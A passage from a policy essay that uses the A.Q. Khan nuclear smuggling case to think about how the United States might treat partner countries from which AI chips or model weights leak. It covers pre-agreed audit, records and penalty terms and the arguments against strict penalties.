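Most published comparisons between nuclear and AI policy do not address how to treat a partner whose nationals leak technology, so using the Khan case for that purpose extends this literature. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and sorted them into four other areas: early development, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz found that nuclear history can be useful even where the technologies differ, for example as a warning about what not to do.

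| | Khan's centrifuge trade | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Easy for drawings, hard for machines | Very hard | Immediate |
| Recovery | Libya gave up its machines; drawings stayed in circulation | Possible if investigators find the chips | Never certain |
| Delay before use | Often years | Short | Short, if the thief has chips |
| Physical traces | Uranium particles | None comparable | None |
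| Source of the leak | A state laboratory and private firms | Mostly private firms | Employees or hackers |
| American control of supply | Weak | Strong | Strong only for American models with unpublished weights |

Chips are the closer match to nuclear material. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), both have civilian and military uses, require large investments, can be counted, and come from a concentrated supply chain. Smuggled chips need power, maintenance and eventually replacement, so investigators and suppliers have further chances to cut off the buyer. But Hatz reports objections from earlier work that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that nothing in the nuclear field closely resembles the release of a trained model's weights.

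Khan's electronic drawings partly resemble stolen model weights, because nobody could count the copies. But a buyer with drawings still had to build and run centrifuges, and Libya had centrifuges for years without completing a cascade. A stolen model, however, works as soon as the thief loads it onto enough chips. Penalties after a theft of weights can therefore do little to limit the damage, and they are useful mainly for making the next host more careful.

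Even a careful host country might fail to prevent the theft of model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but warned that data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. If supervision barely reduces the chance of such a theft, the first premise is false, and punishing the host country would achieve little.

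The prominence of private companies in AI is a smaller difference from the Khan case than it seems. Perkovich (2006), in *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network*, emphasised the network's prosperous Western dealers and thought greed was their central motive. Whether a court can punish the company matters more. The United States can fine a large American manufacturer, but a shell company may have no assets to seize. On Posner and Sykes's reasoning, the argument for penalising Singapore is weak while it is prosecuting suspects in the Nvidia case, but would be much stronger if it had pardoned them.

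Washington also has leverage over chips that it lacked over centrifuges. Pakistan could make its own centrifuges, but most countries cannot make advanced AI chips. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of frontier computing power. If Washington withholds next year's chips from a partner, it penalizes that partner and leaves fewer chips to smuggle.

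But Washington needs its partners too. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American companies design, so a threat to cut it off would hardly be credible. American companies also want data centres in Southeast Asia and the Gulf. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, one reason the Trump administration gave for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule was that it could complicate diplomacy with key partners. Under the formula, a partner that Washington needs badly can expect a waiver.

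The leverage that comes from withholding chips may not last. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) warn in *How to Catch a GPU* that dangerous capabilities may eventually require less computing power, which would let more actors break an agreement and make it harder to enforce. Withholding chips would then be less effective even if every partner remained as careful as before.

Partners can also fall short because they lack inspectors. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by CSIS, another Washington research group, found that allies could generally impose some chip controls, but that results also depended on their enforcement capacity and willingness to act. Washington can help with capacity by paying for training or sharing intelligence. This lowers the cost of supervision, so a smaller penalty is enough.

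Pressure alone got Malaysia to adopt a rule on AI chip exports quickly, but perhaps not one that covered the trade Washington most wanted to stop. In March 2025 The Diplomat's *Malaysia to Tighten Chip Controls After Pressure From US, Report Says* relayed a report of the planned controls. By July Malaysia required permits and 30 days' notice for exports of advanced American AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). But the directive applies only where work on weapons of mass destruction may be involved. A guide from the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, therefore calls it unclear whether officials would look closely at chips going to Chinese companies for AI applications.

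### The 2004 package applied to an invented leak

Suppose a partner country's state-owned data centre hosts a leading American AI model. The centre's director, a popular public figure, copies the weights and sells them, along with 4,000 American chips, to buyers in two other countries. The United States has a military base in the partner country, and American companies are building more data centres there.

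If Washington followed its 2004 approach, the director would confess on television that he had acted alone, and his president would pardon him. American investigators would send written questions through the partner's government. Most urgently, they would need to know who had copies, whether the buyers had removed the model's safeguards, and whether there was another customer. In Khan's case, relayed answers were slow and hard to test. With a leaked model, the buyers could also make more copies while investigators waited for each reply.

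Washington would later blacklist the director and his shell companies. This might help with the chips by making spare parts and replacements harder to buy, but it would do nothing about the weights. Congress might then make new chip licences conditional on the partner's cooperation, in wording as loose as section 203's. The administration could certify cooperation if the partner had passed on some answers, or waive the condition if it had not. A new international rule on securing weights might prevent another leak, but it would not require an account of this one.

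This approach would keep the base and the data centres open, and the partner might supply the names of middlemen. But the partner's government would have lost almost nothing, and other hosts would notice. In the formula, the chance of a waiver would be close to 100 per cent, so the penalty would give them almost no extra reason to spend money on supervision.

### Terms agreed before the chips arrive

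In 2004 Washington was asking Pakistan for help after the leaks had happened. With AI chips, it could settle the terms before approving exports, while the partner country still wants the chips. The terms proposed in the table draw on the failures of the Khan case and on published ideas. The stepped penalties are adapted from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty under which an international body could respond to a breach by requiring more monitoring, making a country give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions.

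| Element | Possible term | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The partner hands over access logs, shipping papers and payment records within ten days | They may expose trade secrets or intelligence work |
| Suspects | Investigators from both countries question them together on the partner's soil, and prosecutors cannot use the answers against them | The partner's officials may intimidate them |
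| Penalties | Extra audits, then a pause in chips for the operator, then a pause for the country; state sanctions only if senior officials took part | The two governments may dispute the facts |
| Waivers | Each lasts 90 days, covers one penalty and comes with published reasons; none covers the duty to provide records and suspects | A president may avoid making the finding that triggers a penalty |
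| Reporting | A partner that has passed its audits faces no penalty for a leak it reports promptly | It may report only leaks that others would probably discover |

The agreement could pause new licences automatically if the records do not arrive on time, which would make it harder for a president to avoid a finding. As with section 203, the benefits would stop by default, and officials would only have to check whether the deadline had been met.

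In the invented case, investigators would learn from the logs who had copied the weights and when, and the shipping papers would help them trace the chips. They could question the director within days and compare his answers with the records. If the partner had passed its audits and reported the leak, it would face no penalty. If it had neglected security, its data centre would receive no new chips for a time, and if it hid the director, the pause would extend to the whole country.

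These measures could identify the buyers, recover some chips and expose any further sale, but they would not bring the weights back. The partner might still refuse to make a national hero available, as Pakistan probably would have. It would then face consequences it had accepted in advance, and Washington would have a public record of the refusal.

Some governments would reject such terms. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judged that states were probably less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a relatively low priority, but that this could change as the risks became more pressing. Limiting the strictest terms to sites with large numbers of chips or valuable weights would make them easier to accept.

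### The case against strictness

Nuclear policy experts have long disagreed about how strictly to treat careless states. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) proposed a "negligence doctrine", under which the United States would retaliate against a state if terrorists used its poorly guarded material in a nuclear attack. Levi (2008), in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, argued that such threats would backfire against countries like Pakistan and Russia. A government that feared punishment would hide a theft instead of asking for help to recover the material, and would refuse outsiders access to its facilities.

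In the invented example, the penalty for a leak is $250 million and the chance of a waiver is 10 per cent, so a partner that reports a leak can expect to lose $225 million. If it stays silent, it has an even chance of escaping discovery, so it can expect to lose only $112.5 million. Washington could make reporting cheaper than silence by cutting the penalty by 80 per cent for prompt reporting, which would reduce the expected loss to $45 million. But if the partner planned to report every leak, supervision would then save it only $9 million a year, less than half of what it costs, so the partner would do little to prevent leaks.

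Levi's alternative avoids most of this trade-off. He wanted Washington to promise states no consequences for reporting a theft, and to hold them responsible for their everyday security instead, for example by making military sales to Pakistan depend on it. Suppose a partner's access to chips is worth $30 million a year and depends on audits that catch poor supervision 80 per cent of the time. Neglecting supervision would then cost the partner an expected $24 million, more than the $20 million it would save. If the audits caught it only 60 per cent of the time, the expected loss would fall to $18 million and the partner would gain by neglecting supervision.

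Levi also thought threats would add little because Pakistan and Russia already feared nuclear terrorism at home. That argument is weaker for AI chips, because a server smuggled to a Chinese company does little direct harm to Malaysia, just as a centrifuge sold to Libya did little direct harm to Pakistan. The argument applies better to stolen weights, which criminals could use to attack the partner country's own computer systems.

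Strictness could also drive partners to other suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski write that "coercion invites exit" and cite Galileo, the satellite navigation system that Europe built because the United States could deny it GPS in a crisis. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, although the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

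Partners can replace American models more easily than American chips. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that in July the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which independent measures place within one generation of the best American models. Any country with enough computing power can now run it without Washington's permission. Withholding models is therefore a weak penalty. Withholding chips is a stronger one, though it may push partners towards Chinese hardware over time.

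The June order is better evidence against unpredictable restrictions than against strict ones. It had no published criteria and at first made no exception for allies. A partner that knew which failures would make it lose chips, and how to get them back, would have less reason to look for another supplier.

Partners would also object if they had to open their records and the United States did not. According to Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The United States could reduce similar suspicion among its partners by accepting the same duty to provide records when chips leak from American companies.
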